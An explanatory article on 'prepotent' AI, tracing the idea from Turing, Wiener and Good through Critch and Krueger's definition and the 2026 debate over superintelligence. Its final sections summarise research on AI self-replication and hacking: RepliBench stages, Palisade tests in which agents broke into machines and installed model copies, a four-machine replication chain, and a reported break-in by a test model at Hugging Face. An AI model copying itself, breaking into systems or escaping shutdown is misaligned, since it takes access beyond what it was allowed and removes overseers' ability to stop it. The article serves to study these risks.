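# Prepotent technologies: could a single AI system decide humanity's long-term future?

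## Background: the question and where it came from

Since the middle of the twentieth century, people who study computing have asked whether machines could take charge of the world. A narrower question is whether one artificial intelligence (AI) system could permanently fix what happens to humanity. For example, a system might run laboratories, mines and factories better than any company can, and keep enlarging them after everyone agreed that it should stop, because nobody could stop it. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compared people in such a position with other animals, which cannot contend with the industrial expansion of humans. They called a technology *prepotent* if, roughly, it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could then halt or undo the change. The philosopher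 Nick Bostrom uses a related term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or were built by the same people. The "single AI system" in the question could therefore be one program or thousands of programs run by rival companies. *Deployment* means putting a system to use in the world, but Critch and Krueger also count the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent, because people lose control from then on much as they would if they had switched on a prepotent system.

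An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction because, they argue, it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees it matters. They also give a rough reason to look for the danger in human activity. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event at the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without one. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries without a natural extinction, so the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the coming century. They call this application of the rule naive and treat the figure as an upper estimate. The figure covers only natural causes, and a new technology has no comparable record from which to estimate its risk.

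*Alignment* means making an AI system behave well by the values of someone else. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) specifies that this may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system aligned with its owner's values could therefore still harm everyone else. *Superintelligence* is Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt work on superintelligence, similarly describes it in a petition as a system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (quoted by CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

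### From Turing to Bostrom

In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to rule mankind. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, returned to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. In the passage that Critch and Krueger reprint, he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits on one another, so people should at some stage expect them "to take control".

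Turing did not explain in that passage why people would fail to intervene. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered an explanation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and Wiener expected human understanding of such machines to lag behind what they did. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. With a machine that handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His argument applies even if the machine is only faster than its owner and no cleverer, and in this respect he came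 closer to Critch and Krueger than most of the writers in between.

The British mathematician I. J. Good added a feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al.). Good supported building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

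For decades afterwards, few scientists accepted the idea. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that runaway machine progress might end in human extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees later placed him at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Burden et al. think this scepticism was reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet offered a formal framework or any observations to support the claims. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments and treated advanced systems as rational agents pursuing goals. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and it brought the subject to a much wider public.

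### Why Critch and Krueger wanted a new word

Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, thought that superintelligence was physically possible and plausibly sufficient to threaten human survival. But they argued that a system might endanger humanity without meeting Bostrom's definition, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Their example is a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any ordinary sense. The virus copies itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond, and the animal dies as a side effect.

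Critch and Krueger also wanted a threshold that did not depend on AI resembling a rational agent, one that has goals and chooses the means to reach them. Bostrom's argument that people probably could not stop a superintelligence seemed to them to assume such an agent, but AI might develop along other lines, for instance as a mass of interacting tools with no common purpose. They therefore looked for the least that would be enough to pose an existential risk, which they called "minimum viable existential risks", and set the threshold by what a technology does to the Earth and whether people can stop it. In a note on *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks people can) or superintelligence, but "adequate to pose a substantial existential risk".

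"Prepotent" is an old word in English meaning very powerful or predominant. Related words in several languages descended from Latin also mean arrogant or despotic, a sense the two researchers did not intend.

Under their threshold, a forecaster who waits for AI to match people at everything could miss a prepotent system that is poor at most tasks but overwhelmingly capable at one. The forecaster could also mistake a system for prepotent because it outperforms everyone at every mental task, even though people can still switch it off and reverse its effects. Bostrom thinks that combination is unlikely, but the definitions allow it.

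Critch and Krueger did not set out to prove that an AI catastrophe was likely, and in 2020 they judged existing AI too limited, in ability and in range of use, to threaten human existence. Most researchers at the time did not expect that to change soon. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

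### The question in late 2026

Expected timelines had shortened considerably by the autumn of 2026, at least among people working at AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News reported these statements alongside an incident in which an AI model that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that even successfully controlling superintelligent systems would be dangerous, because they would then obey "a tiny handful of people". His worry is closer to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage than to prepotence, since people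 remain in command in his scenario.

Others rejected the premise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of those capabilities. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview and thought it very harmful for such talk to become the dominant discourse (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026).

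On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical reasoning. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 25 November Alpöge's colleagues had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version with several software tools and found no errors. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

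Human understanding of the proof lagged well behind the checking. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood it, and Rubinstein's explanation of the ideas had reached 265 pages with several steps still missing. Wiener had described this kind of delay in his warning about machines that act before people understand what they are doing. The delay did no harm here because a proof does nothing in the world while mathematicians work to understand it.

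Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, drew a larger conclusion. "Superintelligence is arriving", he wrote on X on 22 November, in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. His reasoning resembles Good's, and he treats the proof as evidence that self-improving AI is close. He argued that AI research is far less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models that can prove the hypothesis will be intelligent enough to automate that research and improve themselves. He wrote that they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Wang found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", his term for AI that keeps improving AI without limits. He also attacked the view, common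 in his industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task is to make it safe.

In a follow-up the next day, which ETV Bharat reproduced in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the first post but complained, Common Dreams reported, that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down or stop nor called for governments to step in. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Wang therefore had a commercial interest in persuading people that the technology is powerful. LeCun, who has founded an AI company, also has a stake in the debate,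 so the arguments on both sides have to be judged mostly on their merits rather than on who makes them.

On the day of Wang's first post, LeCun replied to Musk's claim that the proof showed superintelligence had arrived. He said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training. Some readers quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) answered that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

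LeCun's examples are good evidence that AI in 2026 is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in practically every field, but they are much weaker evidence about prepotence. A system that cannot drive through a snowstorm might still act too fast, or spread too widely, for people to stop it. Critch and Krueger chose their threshold with systems of such uneven abilities in mind. Wang's argument falls short for a different reason. Even if models do take over AI research within a few years, we would still not know whether the systems they produced could transform the Earth, or whether people acting together could shut them down.

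## What makes a technology prepotent

Both of these unknowns come straight from the definition of prepotence. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat (currently the Earth) and the transformation meets two conditions:

- Impact: the transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
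- Unstoppability: no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed that it should end.

Redirecting a change does not count as stopping it. If automated factories were spreading over farmland and people could divert them into deserts but not halt their growth, the factories would still be prepotent. A technology is not prepotent if people can either stop or reverse the change it causes, so one they can halt does not qualify even if they cannot repair the damage. If the change is over before anyone can react, whether the technology is prepotent depends on whether people can undo the change.

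Everyone alive, acting together, can do at least as much as any smaller group, so the unstoppability condition depends on whether all living people could end the change if they all wanted to. Those people include the system's owners. If a company's directors can switch off a system that the rest of the world is powerless to stop, that system is not prepotent, however badly the directors use it.

It is less clear what people can do when they are unanimous, since they may all want the same outcome and still fail to carry out a joint plan. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagines an AI system that divides people with private offers and threats whenever they try to organise. Everybody wants the system to stop, but nobody can keep the others united for long enough, and Critch counts the system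 as prepotent. Yet he also says that climate change is still stoppable, because people would succeed if everyone agreed to stop now. These judgements are consistent if unanimity removes the disagreements that people create themselves but not those that the technology creates. The definition does not make this distinction, but without it every technology that people fail to regulate would count as prepotent.

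### One system, many units

Critch and Krueger apply the definition to technologies as well as systems. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compares AI systems to strawberries, which we can count, and AI technology to strawberry jam, which we can only have more or less of. Even if a developer is right that one system poses no threat to civilisation, others will soon copy and modify it, and the resulting technology may be dangerous.

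We can also describe a technology as one very large system. Critch mentions the internet, and all the world's self-driving cars taken together. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical study of what it would mean for AI to take power from people, Adam Bales likewise finds it unclear how to tell AI systems apart, and so how to count them. His argument doesn't depend on whether many systems are running or many copies of one.

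Critch and Krueger give an example in which two groups produce a prepotent system without either intending to. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages the development of other machine-learning systems but is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system discovers and uses to acquire the missing ability. A regulator who inspected each group's work separately might have approved both. The single AI system that decides humanity's future could therefore be one that nobody designed as a whole.

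### Testing the definition on familiar cases

Under a strict reading of the definition, no technology already in use can exceed humanity's total impact on the Earth, because that total includes the technology's own effects. Existing technologies are therefore mainly useful for testing the unstoppability condition.

| Case | Scale of impact | Could everyone together stop or reverse it? | Prepotent? |
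|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | A large share of humanity's total | Yes, by ceasing to burn them | No |
| Nuclear arsenals | Limited unless used | Yes, by dismantling them | No |
| The internet | Arguably comparable to a past revolution | Yes, if all operators switched off their equipment | No |
| A fast-spreading pathogen | Depends on how deadly it is | Perhaps not | Possibly |
| Agriculture | A large share of humanity's total | Only if most people starved | Depends on what cost counts as "unable" |
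| Beneficial infrastructure that nobody can undo | Very large, by assumption | No | Yes |

Fossil fuels are not prepotent, because people could stop burning them if they all chose to. Governments have struggled for decades to cut emissions, and much of the warming so far would last for centuries after emissions ceased, but neither ordinary political failure nor lasting damage makes a technology unstoppable.

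Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses them as an example of *lock-in*, where a technology becomes so established that changing course is extremely difficult. On this view, warfare will never be the same because the world now knows how to make the weapons. People cannot unlearn this, but if everyone agreed, they could dismantle every warhead and build no more. During a nuclear war, however, nobody could recall a ballistic missile after launch. Because the arsenals are stoppable but the consequences of using them may not be, anyone who applies the definition has to specify which transformation they mean.

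Critch and Krueger mention the internet as a machine that has no owner and is "not so easy to shut down by legitimate means". This is largely because no government or company has the right to turn off everyone's equipment. If everyone agreed to shut the internet down, the operators of cables, routers and data centres could switch them off. Having no owner would therefore not be enough to make an AI system prepotent, though it might delay any attempt to stop the system until the attempt could no longer succeed.

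A pathogen is the clearest familiar example of something that can spread against the wishes of everyone alive. Agreement would help people isolate themselves and share vaccines, but the pathogen might still spread too fast for them to stop it. It is less obvious whether a pathogen would meet the impact condition, because the definition concerns humanity's *habitat*, and a disease that infected only people could leave air, water and soil much as they were. Critch and Krueger treat any AI that makes human survival impossible as automatically prepotent, so they would presumably count the loss of humanity as a large enough change to the Earth.

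The definition of prepotence doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. Critch imagines a technology that builds facilities around the world to look after people's health and education, perhaps forever. This technology may do a great deal of good, but because nobody can stop it, it is as prepotent as one that poisons the atmosphere.

### What the definition leaves open

Giving up a technology can be physically possible but disastrous. People could stop farming tomorrow, but foraging could feed only a small fraction of the more than eight billion people alive. Electricity presents a milder version of the same problem. Critch thinks humanity probably could give it up, with great difficulty, if everyone decided to, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* warns that trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

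Under a literal reading of the definition, agriculture and electricity are both stoppable, because people are able to give them up, however much harm that would do. But Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a technology could become prepotent largely by being intertwined with how people live, which suggests that he counts a technology as unstoppable if stopping it would do too much harm. Critch and Krueger want to identify threats to human survival, so a technology should at least count as unstoppable if the only way to stop it would kill everyone. If stopping it would do less harm than that, anyone who calls it prepotent needs to say how much harm they consider too much.

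The definition also sets no time limit. Suppose people would need 200 years to dismantle a network of automated mines that will exhaust the world's fresh water in 50. They could stop it, but too late to save the water. A workable test would compare the time people need with the time they have before the damage becomes permanent. It is also hard to establish that a technology is prepotent. Critch and Krueger write that after a prepotent deployment humanity has "no further ability" to stop or reverse the change, which is a prediction about every later generation. At deployment, people could show at most that they cannot stop it yet.

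A third gap concerns causation. In a footnote, Critch and Krueger ask whether System A "brings about" an uninhabitable Earth if it builds System B and B makes the Earth uninhabitable. They leave the question open, but add that any scientific claim that a system will not "bring about" such conditions must first define that phrase. The same gap affects prepotence, because a system that people can easily switch off might first design another that they cannot. If only direct effects count, A could pass a safety assessment the day before it produced B. But counting every later consequence would make the category very wide, and it might then include Group B's open-source algorithm. Developers could count the systems that A would foreseeably build in its normal operation, but Critch and Krueger do not propose a rule.

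### When people grow weaker

Critch and Krueger define prepotence relative to humanity, so a system can become prepotent without changing. They describe a conflict among humans that destroys resources or the ability to coordinate, while AI systems already in use keep operating as before. People could then be unable to control or survive effects they could have managed before the conflict. Critch and Krueger discuss this as a way for a system to become unsurvivable, but a weakened humanity could lose the ability to stop a system well before it lost the ability to survive.

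The decline could also be slow, because people who hand most of their work to machines may become mentally and physically weaker. Critch and Krueger call this *human enfeeblement*. They recommend monitoring physical health, attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills so that someone would notice a widespread decline.

If AI manages an electricity grid, and the engineers who could run it by hand retire without anyone learning their skills, people may be unable to take back control even though the software has not changed. A safety assessment from the year of deployment would then be out of date. Human capacity can also grow, for example through better tools for detecting and disabling AI systems. The definition does not specify whether those tools may include other AI systems. If they may, people could count as able to stop one system even if they had to rely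 on another that they do not understand.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI inside a wider category, *transformative AI*, a term they take from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI has effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not people can stop it. Critch's example in the Future of Life Institute interview is a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that every roof has them and the world barely needs fossil fuels. Countries would depend less on one another for energy, which would change geopolitics. But people could stop the robot by agreeing not to answer the door, so it would be transformative but not prepotent.

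Critch and Krueger say that transformative AI corresponds only "roughly" to their impact condition. A transformative system needs to have only as much impact as one revolution, such as the industrial revolution, whereas a strict reading of the impact condition requires as much impact as humanity has had on the Earth. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, the word "transformative" is ambiguous. It can mean that AI is spreading across many sectors, that it will irreversibly change one important domain, or that it will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI that permanently altered warfare and little else would be transformative in the second sense but would not come near meeting the impact condition.

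*Unsurvivable AI* is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. A system counts as unsurvivable once people are doomed, which may be long before they die. Critch and Krueger's report also calls such systems *misaligned prepotent AI*, or MPAI. Critch said in the interview that some readers of a draft preferred that name, but he thinks "unsurvivable" is the better word because drawing the line for misalignment at extinction is a value judgement. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that a prepotent system that kept everyone alive in permanent misery would not count as misaligned, though many people would consider that future worse than extinction.

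*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a distinction similar to the one between losing control and dying out. It treats the full disempowerment of humanity as one premise and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe as another. Its author put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022. These are rough personal estimates that cover the whole chain of premises, so they are not estimates of the probability of prepotent AI.

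Bales divides disempowerment into three kinds: *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good daily lives; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. Prepotence does not guarantee any of these in full. Under Critch's benevolent infrastructure, for example, people could live well and have some say in where it builds next, but could not stop it from building. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative.

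Critch and Krueger mention one more category, *extinctive AI*, which lies between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. An extinctive system leads to human extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every point. They set this category aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent systems would be unsurvivable by default. But humanity could also die out because of a technology that people were able to stop and never did. Such a technology would not be prepotent, so it would count as merely transformative, alongside technologies that do people no harm. This is awkward because Critch expects the greatest dangers to come from problems that nobody is responsible for.

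The nesting fixes the order in which humanity would lose its options. Write *T*<sub>trans</sub>, *T*<sub>prep</sub> and *T*<sub>MPAI</sub> for the times at which a transformative, a prepotent and an unsurvivable system is first in use. If all three events occur, then

*T*<sub>trans</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>prep</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>MPAI</sub>.

After *T*<sub>trans</sub> the world will change enormously, but a united humanity may still be able to stop or undo the change. After *T*<sub>prep</sub> people can at best influence its course, and they might not notice when they lose the ability to stop it. After *T*<sub>MPAI</sub> they cannot prevent their own extinction. The three times may coincide, for instance if a developer releases a system that is already unsurvivable, or they may be years apart, because a system in use can become prepotent and later unsurvivable.

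### Why a prepotent system need not be superintelligent

Prepotence depends on whether humanity acting together can stop a technology's effects, not on how many fields the technology has mastered. A technology could therefore be prepotent because of one overwhelming strength, such as the ability to run science and industry without human help, copy itself very quickly or manipulate people.

By definition, a superintelligence need not be prepotent. A superintelligent program that only answered mathematical questions, on a computer its operators could unplug, would meet Bostrom's definition but neither of Critch and Krueger's conditions. Whether it would stay confined is an empirical question. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog essay prompted by *ARCHES*, asks whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is even a meaningful idea, and suggests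 that a superintelligence would arguably be an existential risk only if it were prepotent. That suggestion seems too strong, because a government might use an obedient superintelligence to design weapons and then destroy humanity with them, even though its officials could have switched the machine off at any time.

### Would an aligned prepotent system be acceptable?

Critch and Krueger accept that people might survive a prepotent system if its creators took great care, but they consider building one an unnecessary risk and ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" Critch went further in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying, "We should never make prepotent AI." His main reason is that people survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so most changes on this scale would kill them. While people keep control, they can correct a change that starts to go wrong.

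Many people Critch knows take the opposite view, arguing that humanity may well destroy itself, so the best plan is to build a machine powerful enough to control the Earth and protect people from one another. He finds the reasoning coherent but the plan very dangerous, because a failed attempt would be fatal. Let *p* be the chance that such a machine is unsurvivable, and *q* the chance that humanity destroys itself without one. If survival is all that matters, and a machine that works protects people forever, then building it makes sense only if *p* is less than *q*. Critch believes *p* is very high, although he concedes that he may be the one who is confused and that aligning such a system might be easy. Stoppable AI could lower *q*, since Critch and Krueger expect safe systems to help prevent other catastrophes. The plan should therefore be compared with a future that has a great deal of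 useful AI, rather than with the world as it is.

He also objects to the plan because he worries that, if ten laboratories were working on a safe way to take over the world, one of them might wrongly believe it had succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 5% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one would make it is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Ten laboratories working on stoppable systems could make mistakes just as often, but other people would have a chance to correct those mistakes.

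Some of the disagreement is about freedom rather than survival. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre distinguishes AI that is safe from AI that is under control. He gives the example of parents, who try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. The comparison is imperfect because children grow up and take charge of their own lives, while people under a prepotent guardian would do so only if the guardian chose to step aside.

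Bales reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that we should want to avoid domination even if the dominating party never uses its power. Bales also describes a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit, without disempowering the players. A defender of aligned prepotent AI might hope that humanity could consent to a guardian in the same way, but people could not remove a prepotent guardian as a team can dismiss its coach, even if they unanimously withdrew their consent. Bales leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable, and observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

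An institution that enforced a worldwide ban on prepotent AI would not itself be prepotent if people ran it, because they could abolish it when they all agreed to. The definition requires that a technology withstand even humanity's unanimous opposition, so firmly resisting a company or a state that wants an exception is not enough. This answers the argument that prepotence is unavoidable because a ban would have to last indefinitely and withstand every attempt to break it. The ban would be prepotent only if machines enforced it against the wishes of everyone alive.

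The same reasoning partly answers people who want a guardian, because a system can be extremely hard to stop without being prepotent. Its designers could protect it against criminals, rogue governments and even a small majority, and still allow a very broad coalition to shut it down. They would give up only the system's power to overrule that coalition. But a shutdown mechanism has to exist physically, so someone may steal it, or may disable it and make the system prepotent.

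## Whether people could stop such a system

A shutdown mechanism works only while a system depends on something that people control, such as an electricity supply or a building full of computers. Critch and Krueger think AI could probably outgrow that dependence. They see no reason why humans, as a product of evolution, should be unsurpassable at controlling their physical surroundings. This establishes at most that prepotent AI is possible in principle. To suggest how it might arise, they describe three capabilities, any one of which they think could be enough:

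- Technological autonomy: outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new, independent research and engineering.
- Replication speed: copying itself and consuming the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.
- Social acumen: manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

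Whether any of these would make a system impossible to stop depends on what it would still need from people and how quickly they could withdraw it.

### Technological autonomy

An AI system that outperformed every research laboratory might build a second, prepotent system if whatever sets its priorities directed it to. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its laboratories and industry until people could not contend with them. Either route requires building things such as automated factories, which need a site, materials and power, and people can withhold all of these. People could therefore still stop a system that only did research, however good its designs were. Stopping it would be much harder once it ran the mines, power stations and chip factories it needed, perhaps because people had willingly built them for it.

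*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes this independence in its description of an AI that could threaten humanity. Such an AI would be highly integrated with key systems and able to act in both the digital and the physical world and survive without human maintainers. Vermeer also assumes that the AI's goals would lead it to threaten people. Critch and Krueger's argument does not need that assumption, because an expanding industry could be unstoppable whatever its purpose.

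The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills that research requires. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. The best models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts at solving problems in laboratory experiments. But models still had trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

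Critch and Krueger's threshold is far higher than beating individual experts, since it refers to the combined efforts of the best people in the world. UK AISI's tests are evidence of progress in research, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could do without human industry, because none of them required a model to keep a factory supplied or a power station running.

### Replication speed

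Critch and Krueger's description of this capability makes the system unstoppable by definition, because it multiplies "too quickly" for people to intervene. The important questions are how fast that would have to be and what the system would be copying. Software can spread across existing computers, but it runs out of suitable machines, and those machines eventually break. To consume the Earth's resources, a system would also have to manufacture hardware, which would require much of the industrial independence described above. Software alone could still be enough if it did irreversible damage before people removed it.

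Current tests measure only the copying of software. UK AISI uses RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four stages: obtaining a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), obtaining computing power, installing the model, and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. UK AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

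A model can have a high average score on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). UK AISI therefore treats the benchmark mainly as a way to rule replication out. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

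Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an AI agent to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a model there, and counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered queries. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so they copied a version of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. The smaller Qwen model in the last row copied itself.

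| Model | Refusals | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
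| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals lowered GPT-5.4's overall success rate by more than half, but they offer little protection with a model like Qwen, because anyone who downloads it can train it not to refuse. In a separate demonstration, a single instruction started a chain of copies across four machines on three continents. Each copy broke into the next machine and started another copy there without human help. The researchers ended the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

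The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even a medium level of monitoring might make the results far less alarming. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes of data, which a company monitoring its network might well notice. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present, because it needs too much computing power.

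We can estimate how much these obstacles matter by asking, as epidemiologists do of infections, how many new copies each copy would make before somebody removed it. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts, so the number of copies would grow if more than one attempt in 240 succeeded. If defenders removed each copy within a day, more than one in 24 would have to succeed. Many of the laboratory success rates are above both thresholds.

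But this calculation assumes that every copy finds a new, suitable target each hour. Only a small fraction of servers reachable over the internet have the graphics processors that these models need. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding servers that have these processors and are also vulnerable. They did not test this, or whether a copy could survive once defenders were looking for it. Suitable servers may become easier to find as capable models come to need less hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, runs on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

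Taking over a company's whole network is harder than entering one unprotected machine. UK AISI tests AI models' ability to do this on simulated networks, including a corporate one that takes 32 steps to attack. Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos, was the first model to complete that attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

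Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10 attempts, and about 11% to 60% for 3. The models also started with access to the network, and CyberScoop describes the simulated networks as small and undefended. Still, models' cyber skills are improving quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was a doubling every 8 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both newer models substantially exceeded even the faster trend. These skills could give a system more computers to run on and let it damage the equipment people would use to stop it.

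The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can also enter the systems of a working company. Breaking into one company falls far short of the Earth-scale change that prepotence requires. A developer can also stop a model under test by ending the test, unless the model has already copied itself to computers outside the developer's control. The incident is therefore better evidence that developers may fail to confine a model than that humanity could not stop one.

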